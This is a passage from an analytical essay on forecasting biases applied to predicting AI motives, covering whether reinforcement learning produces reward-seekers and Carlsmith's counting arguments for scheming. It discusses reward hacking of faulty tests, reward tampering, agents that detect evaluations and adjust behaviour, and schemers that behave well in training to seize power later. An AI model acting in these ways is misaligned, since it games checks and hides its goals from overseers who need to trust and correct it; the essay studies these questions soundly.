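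Suppose there are four possible explanations, each with a support of 3. Someone who considers all four separately gives each a probability of 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. Someone who considers only the first, and lumps the other three together as "something else", may give the lump a support of 4.5 instead of 9. The first explanation then gets 3 / (3 + 4.5), or 40%. If people do this for each explanation in turn, the four probabilities add up to 160%.

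Physicians came close to that total in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, a study by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995). The researchers told 52 physicians about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack, and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the estimates add up to 164%.

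The excess appeared only when "something else" covered several outcomes that nobody had named, which suggests that people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. To test this, the researchers asked some medical students for the chance that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that the same patient would die there. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

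Redelmeier and colleagues also tested the effect of naming more alternatives. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors and told them that she had only one condition. Half of the doctors divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three further diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave it and the three added diagnoses a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second, although both had read the same description.

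Doctors may rate a diagnosis as more likely when asked about it because they reasonably assume that nobody would ask about a far-fetched one. But Redelmeier and colleagues point out that people also overrate a hypothesis when they know that chance determined which one they would judge. In one test, people took the last digit of their own phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the ten digits added up to more than 100%.

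When people judge the probability of each possibility separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 100%, and the excess grows when the evidence fits every possibility. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. The participants judged the probability of each major separately, and only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit all four majors, than when it was French literature or modern physics.

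Koehler and colleagues suggest that people neglect the alternatives to a hypothesis more when that hypothesis has more support. In their model, people multiply the support for the alternatives by 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the support for the hypothesis they are considering and b is a constant. If the four explanations above each have a support of 3 and b is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.7, and people judge each explanation to be 3 / (3 + 0.7 × 9), or about 32%, likely. If new evidence doubles the support for all four, the multiplier falls to 0.4 and the judged probability of each rises to 6 / (6 + 0.4 × 18), or about 45%. Each explanation now seems more likely, although the evidence favours none of them over the others. Similarly, a forecaster who sees a suspiciously high score could become more confident of a favourite exploit even though other exploits would explain the score equally well.

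Unpacking a category into examples can also make it seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in 2004 that this can happen when the examples are unusual, presumably because the weak examples distract people from the strong ones. Someone who wants to take the alternatives seriously should therefore begin with the most plausible ones.

### The number of items on the list

How a question divides the possibilities also affects the answer, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, as the principle of indifference recommends, and then adjust too little for what they know. That starting point depends on how someone happened to write the list.

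Suppose a person would give some event a 10% chance on reflection, but their actual estimate is a weighted average of that figure (70%) and an equal share of the probability among the options listed (30%). If the options are that the event happens or doesn't, an equal share is 50% and the estimate is 7% + 15% = 22%. If the event is one of five on a list, an equal share is 20% and the estimate is 7% + 6% = 13%.

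The same tendency may explain part of the fault-tree result. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, so an equal division would give those three 43%. Without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the tree had four, and an equal division would give the same three 75%. The students gave them 53% on the full tree and 86% on the shorter one. Fox and Clemen argue that the explanations Russo and Kolzow favoured, availability and ambiguity, cannot fully account for partition dependence. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

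Wording alone can change the partition. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, whereas "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich used such pairs of questions in several small experiments. In one, people read an excerpt from a job candidate's recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

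Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They describe the replication as mostly successful, and the result about the job candidate held up, but the effects were weaker than the original ones. They found no consistent support for one of the other questions, or for a study in which people chose between two options instead of estimating a probability. They also mention a related claim, that people spread their choices of candy according to how it is divided among bowls. One team failed to replicate this and another succeeded. Forecasters can expect the format of a question to matter, but probably less than the early experiments implied.

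### When experts imagine many futures

Forecasters who picture several paths instead of one can still overrate them. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, describes exercises in which specialists on Canada or Japan considered detailed stories about how that country's future might unfold. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

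The exercise had a stronger effect on the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than on hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but their open-mindedness seems to have hurt them here because they could see the merits of each story in turn and raised its probability without lowering the others enough. Imagining several futures only helps if the forecaster then adjusts the probabilities so that they total 100%.

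### Splitting an outcome into too many steps

Detailed stories seem too probable, but a forecaster who corrects for this by splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities can get an answer that is much too low. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 2% overall.

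Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, since outcomes with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver's method was flawed. The probability of each stage has to assume that Trump had survived the previous ones, and surviving three would have shown that his support was stronger than Silver thought. If Trump had a 50% chance at each of the first three stages and an 80% chance at each of the last three, his overall chance would be about 6%.

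Engineers can make the same mistake about safety systems. If a reactor has five emergency cooling systems and each fails one time in a hundred, multiplying gives one chance in ten billion that all five will fail together. Slovic and colleagues describe a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five cooling systems because the electrical cables for the safety systems ran too close together.

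People are also reluctant to call a step nearly certain. Someone who splits a plan into a hundred steps and never gives a step more than a 99% chance cannot give the whole plan more than a 37% chance, even if every step is routine. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary, because there may be another way to reach the outcome.

Listing many alternatives can have the opposite effect. Suppose a hundred independent things could each cause a failure, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance of a failure is about 10%, but a forecaster who never goes below 1% for any item would put it at about 63%. Dividing a forecast into more items can therefore lower the estimate if the outcome needs every item, or raise it if the outcome needs only one.

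Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A plan with ten independent steps, each 95% likely to go well, has about a 60% chance of success. Success makes a good story, but the 40% chance of failure is divided among many mishaps, each too unlikely to seem worth imagining.

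### Remedies that researchers have tested

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. In another version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the percentage of men in the survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. Most gave a higher percentage for the second group. They then tried asking for the number of men out of 100 instead, and asking how many were over 55 before asking how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

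| Form of the question | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with the share over 55 first | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, with the number over 55 first | 360 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many biases in judging probability disappear when questions use frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The table supports a milder version. Having students count men instead of estimating percentages removed more than half of the errors, but a quarter of the students still made the error. Education seems to help too. Among 62 advanced students who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% made the error on the original question. Avoiding the error makes a forecaster's probabilities consistent but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

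Listing the rivals before estimating also has a large effect. It lowered the doctors' estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. Nobody compared their estimates with the correct diagnosis, so we don't know whether the longer list made them more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. This is sensible because a forecaster can bias the result by breaking down only one side. When Fischhoff and colleagues divided one branch of their fault tree into two, people gave it more importance.

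Making the probabilities add up to 100% helps but does not solve the problem. It would have exposed the contradictions in Tetlock's exercises, but the doctors who gave gastroenteritis 31% were already following that rule. Adding a line for unlisted possibilities is not enough either. The students in the fault-tree experiment had such a line and were warned that the named causes probably did not cover everything, yet they still gave it far too little weight. This is another reason to base the catch-all estimate on past experience.

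Past experience is also a better starting point for the whole estimate. In 1980 Slovic and colleagues reported that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. Before the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, its engineers were certain they had solved the many problems that arose during construction. They were judging the dam by the faults they knew about, whereas the record of other dams also includes failures from faults that nobody had noticed.

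Training people to state their confidence more accurately has had mixed results. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants heard a 20-minute lecture about probability and odds before answering questions about causes of death. They improved somewhat but still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers. At those odds they should have been right at least 98% of the time, but they were right 83% of the time.

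The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that forecasters who received less than an hour of training were 6% to 11% more accurate than an untrained group over four years. The training taught people to start from base rates, but it also covered several other techniques, and the researchers could not tell how much each had contributed.

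## Why selection for reward does not single out reward-seeking

People who expect an agent to tamper with its reward often start from an argument about training rather than from base rates. They say that training selects agents for getting reward, so a well-trained agent will want reward and will take it by the most direct route. If this argument worked, it would supply the missing evidence for reward tampering over other exploits, and the people who rely on it would not be privileging a hypothesis.

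### The inference and its premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Training makes behaviour more common if it earns more reward.
2. After enough training, the agent earns about as much reward as it possibly could.
3. Only an agent that aims at reward could earn that much.
4. The trained agent is therefore a reward-seeker.
5. A reward-seeker will go straight for the reward signal, for example by forging the reward record.

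The opening premise fairly describes the update rule, provided it refers to behaviour the agent has actually tried. The claim that the agent ends up earning as much reward as possible is much less secure. Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning methods eventually reach the best policy, but only under conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying every action repeatedly. *Reward is not the optimization target* points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that many current language models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores.

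The last step is weak too, because forging the record may be harder than passing the tests or may have no effect on training. But most of the dispute is about whether earning a lot of reward requires aiming at it.

By the behavioural test in Turner's essay, an agent aims at reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A coding agent would meet this test if it reliably chose full marks for an empty file over writing a working program that nobody scores. The test does not require the agent to represent reward internally, so it is slightly broader than the usual idea of an agent that acts because it expects reward. Training seldom makes an agent choose between the task and the reward, since doing the task normally brings the reward.

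### Selection for whatever accompanies reward

Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner argues that, in general, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself, and there are usually many such things. For example, a coding agent's reward might regularly accompany finished tasks, passing tests and work that meets a grading model's criteria.

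In training, an agent that seeks reward and one that just wants its tests to pass may write the same programs. If they do, they get the same scores and updates, so a high score is not evidence for one over the other.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent did learn a correlate. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, and always put the cheese somewhere near the top right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the network went past it on the way to the corner. It had learned, roughly, to go to the top right and then look for the cheese. In training this worked as well as going to the cheese, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which of the two the network had learned.

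Kokotajlo attributes the result to inductive biases, meaning that a network learns some things more easily than others, and adds that predicting these biases is more an art than a science. Results from a tiny network in a maze may not carry over to a large language model. Still, a forecaster who reasoned only from what the training selected for would have had no reason to expect the network to go to the corner.

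### Blue walls and genetic fitness

Reward-seeking could also begin by accident. Early in training, an agent putting trash away might happen to think that doing so will lead to reward, and training would then strengthen the thought along with the action. Turner replies that an agent working in a blue room might just as well think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and training would strengthen that thought too. "Why consider either scenario to begin with?" he asks. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about the detective who suggested Mortimer Snodgrass.

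The parody is effective but imperfect. Thinking about blue walls would not help the agent decide between the trash can and the floor, because the wall is blue whatever it does. An accurate expectation of reward would help. Language models have also been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and on very little about AI systems that want blue walls. Turner noted in his essay that starting from a pretrained language model would make a difference, which he had not yet tried to analyse. He has since said that he finds direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because these models have already learned what reward is. He still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

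Turner draws another objection from evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry, but it did not produce organisms that try to maximise that fitness. This counterexample is enough to show that "We selected for X, so we got something that pursues X" is not a valid inference, but it does not show how often the conclusion is true.

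Human learning within a lifetime is a closer comparison, because the brain does something like reinforcement learning. Turner observes that most people come to care about things like their dogs, and not primarily about their brains' reward signals. But he accepts that some people care strongly about reward itself, and he guesses in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That choice looks a lot like failing his own test, though pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

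In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy directly from scores, as the update rule for language models does. A model-based agent predicts what its possible actions would lead to and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. Turner's objection is weaker for such an agent because it uses an estimate of future reward to decide. The essay still covers a lot of language model training. But a language model trained by a model-free method can write out a plan and predict how a grader will respond to it, so the training method alone is not enough to tell us how the agent chooses.

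### When reward and the task come apart

Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, replied in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agreed that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything. But he argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Trying to complete the task would do as well only if completing it matched reward perfectly, which would require extraordinary effort from developers.

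An invented example shows how a small mismatch could matter. A coding agent trains on 1,000 problems, 20 of which have a faulty test that rejects every correct program. An agent that always writes correct programs passes 980 problems, while one that works out what each test will accept passes all 1,000. Their average scores differ by only 0.02, all of it from the 20 faulty problems. If one of eight attempts at a faulty problem passes the test, that attempt gets a Ψ of 1 and the other seven get about −0.14 each. Each time this happens, training pushes the agent away from simply doing the task.

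Christiano considers a policy's better score alone a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, even though gradient descent does not always find the best policy. He compared reward-seeking with GPT-3's apparent grasp of what words mean. GPT-3 could have learned only which words tend to occur together, and nobody can say exactly how training first got it beyond that. Turner replied that the two cases differ because a model learning to predict text is given the right answer for every word, while a model in reinforcement learning only gets scores for the things it has tried.

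Christiano also found the comparisons with people unconvincing. He doubted that reinforcement learning explains enough about the human brain for human motives to be informative. On evolution, he noted that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he thought further selection would strengthen it.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden made a similar argument about small mismatches. For example, an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the person will rate highest. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, agreed if other things are equal, but pointed out that they might not be, since details of the algorithm can favour one policy even when another consistently gets slightly more reward.

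Christiano's argument is a good reason not to expect an agent that cares only about completing the task. It is a weaker reason to expect a reward-seeker, because other agents score just as well on the faulty tests. An agent that wants its tests to pass also gets all 1,000, and so does one that writes correct programs but copies the expected answer when a test looks wrong. To favour reward-seeking over these two, training has to include tasks on which they lose points, such as writing essays that a grading model scores without tests.

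### Goals that form early

Byrnes thought that incomplete exploration might let an agent settle on a goal other than reward. In the first few tasks, finishing the task and getting reward go together closely, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task done, and later becomes clever enough to understand its own training, it may avoid situations where finishing the task and getting reward no longer go together, because it can foresee that those situations would change what it wants. People avoid highly addictive drugs for much the same reason. Byrnes added that nobody would want an agent to explore everything, since that would include dropping an anvil on its own head.

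Turner described a similar case in the comments. An agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries enters a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that taking the blueberry will make it want blueberries, which would mean fewer raspberries, so it leaves the blueberry alone. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that can predict the change in its goals should also be able to predict the reward. He bet that EfficientZero, a model-based system, would go for the blueberry. Neither reported running the experiment.

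Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the agent need not avoid anything on purpose, because incomplete exploration alone may leave it with other goals before its policy has settled. He also asked why the best possible policies were the important case, if those were what Christiano's claim was about. But he told Turner that the essay greatly overstated its point, and that fewer researchers had made the mistake than Turner supposed.

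Deliberate avoidance requires some control over one's experience. In a typical coding run the developers choose the problems, and the agent cannot skip the 20 with faulty tests. It can refuse to satisfy a faulty test, but if it satisfies the test in even one of its eight attempts, training reinforces what it did in that attempt. Ngo's point does not depend on such control, so it probably applies to more of today's agents.

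### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that developers could check. Christiano's argument depends on some other behaviour earning more reward than doing the task fairly often, and on the agent producing that behaviour at least occasionally. Developers can estimate both frequencies by auditing their tests and reading a sample of attempts. It is harder to find out what the agent learned on those occasions, which might be a general interest in reward or just a trick for faulty tests.

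One way to tell whether a trained agent seeks reward or has only learned a trick for faulty tests is to give it a new kind of grader, with a flaw unlike any it met in training. The trick would be useless there, but a reward-seeker would have a reason to look for the flaw. Turner has said his own prediction would be falsified by an agent that meets two conditions after standard training, with no instructions to pursue reward and no examples of doing so. It would have to choose more reward over completing the task, when it could not have both, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. The second condition seems too strict, because it excludes a reward-seeker that finds it easier to special-case the tests.

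Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, in the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

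*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

This warning does not depend on his argument from 2022. Models that adjust their behaviour to suit an evaluator lend some support to the general claim that agents exploit weaknesses. They might adjust it because they want reward, because they want approval, or because they have many separate habits. Any of these could be dangerous, but a forecaster still has to choose between them to predict which weakness an agent will exploit next.

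### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to compare such motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the cognitive pattern as its basic unit, meaning any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence on those actions. A pattern should therefore gain influence if it leads to actions that cause training to select it.

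The model's main example is a coding agent with the same reward as the hypothetical agent at the start. Its causal graph, somewhat simplified, runs as follows:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

To judge a motive, the forecaster finds its goal on the graph and asks what an agent that competently pursued that goal would do in training. The forecaster then traces whether those actions would increase the motive's influence in deployment, when people put the AI to real use.

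Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent that wants a high number in the reward log will write good programs if that is the only way to get one, and training will strengthen the motive. If the agent can edit the log and training ignores the log, the agent will waste effort on editing it, and training will weaken the motive. A forecaster would therefore need to know the agent's file permissions to say whether training favours this motive.

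Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this graph.

| Motive | What the agent wants | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence in deployment, or something that closely causes it, such as reward | What it wants is what training selects for |
| Scheming | A later result, such as long-term power | It needs influence in deployment to get that result |
| A kludge | Several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | Between them they cover the situations that come up in training |

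If agents of all three kinds were competent enough, they would all satisfy the faulty tests in training and write whatever comments raised the grading model's score. After training, they could behave very differently. A schemer would probably try to gain power, while a kludge might behave much as before, or do something strange when its usual cues were missing.

An agent with the motive that developers intend is usually not among the best performers in training. If it follows instructions, it loses points whenever training rewards disobedience. Developers can narrow this gap by fixing the reward or by changing the instructions. For example, if they tell the agent during training that it may satisfy a faulty test, doing so is no longer disobedient.

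An agent with a kludge of narrow motives may have none that fits a new kind of task, and training will then strengthen any more general motive that helps. This weakness matters less if developers compute reward in only a few ways, because one motive for each may be enough.

### Priors and what the selection model omits

Training performance cannot distinguish between motives that perform equally well, so other considerations are needed to tell them apart. Mallen and Shlegeris call these implicit priors and compare their effect to that of prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts with the chances below and judges that the intended motive fits the training results only a fifth as well as the others.

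| Motive | Before training results | Relative fit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60% | 0.2 | 23% |
| Kludge | 34% | 1 | 65% |
| Reward-seeking | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| Scheming | 1% | 1 | 2% |

Selection is some evidence for reward-seeking, since it nearly doubles the probability of reward-seeking. But a kludge is still almost seven times as likely as reward-seeking, the same ratio as before selection. A forecaster who names reward-seeking as the probable outcome must be relying on the first column.

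It is hard to say what belongs in the first column. Current models still behave much as their pretraining would suggest, which favours intended or familiar motives, though this influence should shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning. A single general goal may be simpler for a network to store than a long list of narrow ones, but narrow reflexes are quicker to use. Counting arguments give scheming some support, since many different long-term goals would lead to it. But a schemer that only earns reward during training might lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker. These considerations favour different motives, and nobody has measured how much each one matters.

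Developers also influence which motives survive, because they test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike what they find. One kind of test honestly offers the model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. With such tests, a motive's survival no longer depends only on reward, and reward-seeking is no longer among the motives most likely to survive. Schemers have a reason to pass the tests, so the tests could favour them if developers cannot detect them.

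The model omits the order in which an agent learns things. If an agent tries a trick early on and the grader catches it a few times, it may never try the trick again, even though a subtler version would have paid off later. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is somewhat plausible, and that the model would not help much if this were common. Training might also change an agent's beliefs instead of its motives. An agent that wants to help, but loses points for refusing to hardcode an answer, might conclude that the developers want hardcoding. It would then cheat in training but stop if someone convinced it that they didn't, whereas a reward-seeker would have no reason to stop.

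### Reward-seekers and their closest relatives

Even a forecaster who is sure that an agent will be a fitness-seeker still has to decide which kind. Mallen's follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), argues that "among fitness seekers, reward seekers aren't particularly privileged". Several neighbouring goals share the advantages that make wanting reward look plausible. Each is one simple goal that applies to every task and involves no extra reasoning about distant plans.

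A standard reward-seeker wants the reward for the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. But many reinforcement learning methods strengthen each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return on an action is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent could come to care about the return on its current action instead of the total reward for the episode. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an action can bring either 1 point now or 1.05 points one step later. The delayed points give a return of 0.945, so an agent that wants return takes the 1 point now, while an agent that wants the highest total for the episode waits. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. In that case the two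 agents behave identically, so an agent trained entirely in that way could be either kind.

An agent might also want influence in deployment and be willing to give up reward for it. It would turn down the offer in an honest test, because accepting would reveal it. Redwood Research considers such an influence-seeker about as plausible as a reward-seeker, even immediately after training. Some training methods limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to around 20%. Beyond that limit, extra reward brings no extra influence, so an influence-seeker would have little reason to sacrifice other things for a very high reward. Developers who remove every reward-seeker they notice may unintentionally select for influence-seekers.

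These agents would exploit different weaknesses. A reward-seeker would use a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, even if the tests failed and the log still recorded a low score. An influence-seeker might leave the bug alone if using it could get the model withdrawn. An agent that cared only about the return on a single action would find it much harder to carry out a long plan. The prediction that an agent will tamper with its reward because it wants reward therefore depends on whether the agent belongs to this family and, if it does, on which member it is. Mallen describes these as idealised cases and expects real agents to have mixed motives.

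### A toy model in favour of reward-seeking

A better argument for reward-seeking than selection alone appeals to the variety of training tasks. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward, whereas only one strengthens each specialised skill. Turner mentioned this argument in 2022, and a simple mathematical model from March 2026 develops it.

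The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it does not. Its expected reward is

R = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest. L stands for local skill, meaning whatever the agent has learned about that particular task. Training raises p when S is greater than L and lowers it when S is smaller, while S and L themselves improve with practice.

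Suppose reward-seeking starts out rare but useful, with p at 1%, S at 0.6 and L at 0.4. The agent's expected reward is 0.402. Reward-seeking has the advantage, but the agent practises the local skill in 99 of every 100 attempts. If that skill improves quickly, it can become just as rewarding while reward-seeking is still rare. With a single task, reward-seeking may therefore never become common, even though training initially favours it.

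Adding tasks can shift the outcome toward reward-seeking. Suppose a habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from one task to another, and local skills do not carry over at all. Ten similar tasks then reinforce the shared habit about ten times as strongly as one task would, while each local skill is reinforced only by its own task. In the model, reward-seeking prevails above a certain number of tasks, called the critical diversity. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number is. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same pattern.

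Modern agents train on a wide variety of tasks, so this deserves to be taken seriously. It also gives the forecaster a condition under which reward-seeking should do better than its rivals, which the bare appeal to selection did not. The simulations do not show how many tasks a real agent would need, because the scale on which tasks resemble one another was tuned to keep the numbers manageable. The model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that the effects of different tasks are additive. Nobody has yet checked it against a real training run.

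The model's conclusion also assumes that reward-seeking attempts do better on average at the start, and that the habit of reward-seeking carries over to new tasks at least as well as the local skills do. Both assumptions could be false. An AI that reads instructions carefully may do just as well as one that thinks about the grader, and careful reading also carries over to new tasks. The equations would apply equally to any other habit that helps on many tasks, including the pursuit of power. The model's definition of reward-seeking covers agents that want reward for its own sake and agents that want it for some later purpose, including schemers. The model is best read as a reason to expect varied training to produce general motives, of which reward-seeking is one candidate.

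### Spreading belief over several goals

A forecaster can list the rival hypotheses and give each a probability instead of defending one. Kokotajlo did this in April 2025 for Agent-3, a hypothetical AI in the scenario *AI 2027* that works as a fully automated research engineer. The list has six kinds of goal. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, what its developers intended where the two differ, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward, or correlates of reward, including things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and resources. The sixth entry is a catch-all that includes goals absorbed from science fiction about AI.

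Kokotajlo argues, much as Christiano does, that an agent that wants anything other than reward will sometimes score less than it could, and that training will correct it each time. But he notes that such occasions may be rare, that training does not last forever, and that most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement. An alert safety team might also catch a reward-seeking agent by setting up situations in which reward obviously conflicts with the specification.

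Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, then estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Correlates of reward | 50% | 80% | 50% |
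| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to about 250%, which means that each forecaster expects about two and a half prominent goals. Several goals can be prominent in the same agent, so a total above 100% is not the error that Redelmeier's physicians made. All three forecasters also gave at least an 80% chance that the agent would pursue one goal in some circumstances and another goal in others. For example, it might obey the specification when the wording is unmistakable and pursue reward otherwise.

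The three forecasters were colleagues considering the same hypothetical system and the same arguments, yet their estimates that reward would be prominent range from 5% to 50%. None of them thought it more likely than not. They also gave "something else" at least even odds, which is unusually high for a catch-all category. Students in the fault-tree experiment hardly raised their estimate for that category when half the tree was missing.

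How the list divides the possibilities may still have influenced the numbers. Three rows describe an agent that is at least partly aligned with its developers, while a single row covers several kinds of reward-seeker. Splitting the reward row into reward for the episode, return on the action and a high score on the metric might well have raised the total for reward. The forecast also gives no test for whether a goal is "prominent", so even if someone built Agent-3, it would be hard to say which of the three had been closest.

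## Whether counting possible goals can justify a prediction

Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose their probabilities by judgment, and they disagreed widely. A counting argument is meant to rely less on personal judgment. It uses how many of the possible agents have a trait to estimate how likely a trained agent is to have it. The best-known example concerns schemers, which are agents that behave well in training in order to gain power later.

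### Two arguments from the number of schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an AI that gets reward for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer earns high reward only if it wants one of a few things: gold coins, something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. Far more schemers than non-schemers could therefore do well in training. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument concludes directly from this that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

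The comparison assumes that doing well in training is a good way to gain power later. An agent has much less to gain from scheming if its goals would keep changing during training anyway.

Carlsmith does not rely on the strict argument, because training may favour one kind of agent over another. In his analogy, a man named Bob went out to eat in a town with 100 Chinese restaurants, 10 Mexican ones and 10 Thai ones. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, there is an 83% chance he ate Chinese food. If he chose a cuisine first, and we know nothing about his tastes, the chance is closer to a third.

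Training can easily overcome even an enormous difference in the number of possible goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training update could halve the number of remaining goals, 100 updates would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may include more than a million. But the updates help only if something in training disfavors schemers, which can earn the same reward as models with other goals. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, such as checking whether this is the moment to escape.

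Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid them, scheming deserves substantial probability. The number of possible goals still matters in this version. An agent might do well in training because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith would not take that idea seriously just because nobody had ruled it out.

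Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", but something like it accounts for a good part of his estimate of a roughly 25% chance that ordinary methods would turn a capable, goal-directed AI that understands its situation into a schemer. In a footnote he worries that scheming may feel like a serious possibility mainly because the people around him discuss it so much, which would mean he is privileging the hypothesis.

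### The same argument about overfitting

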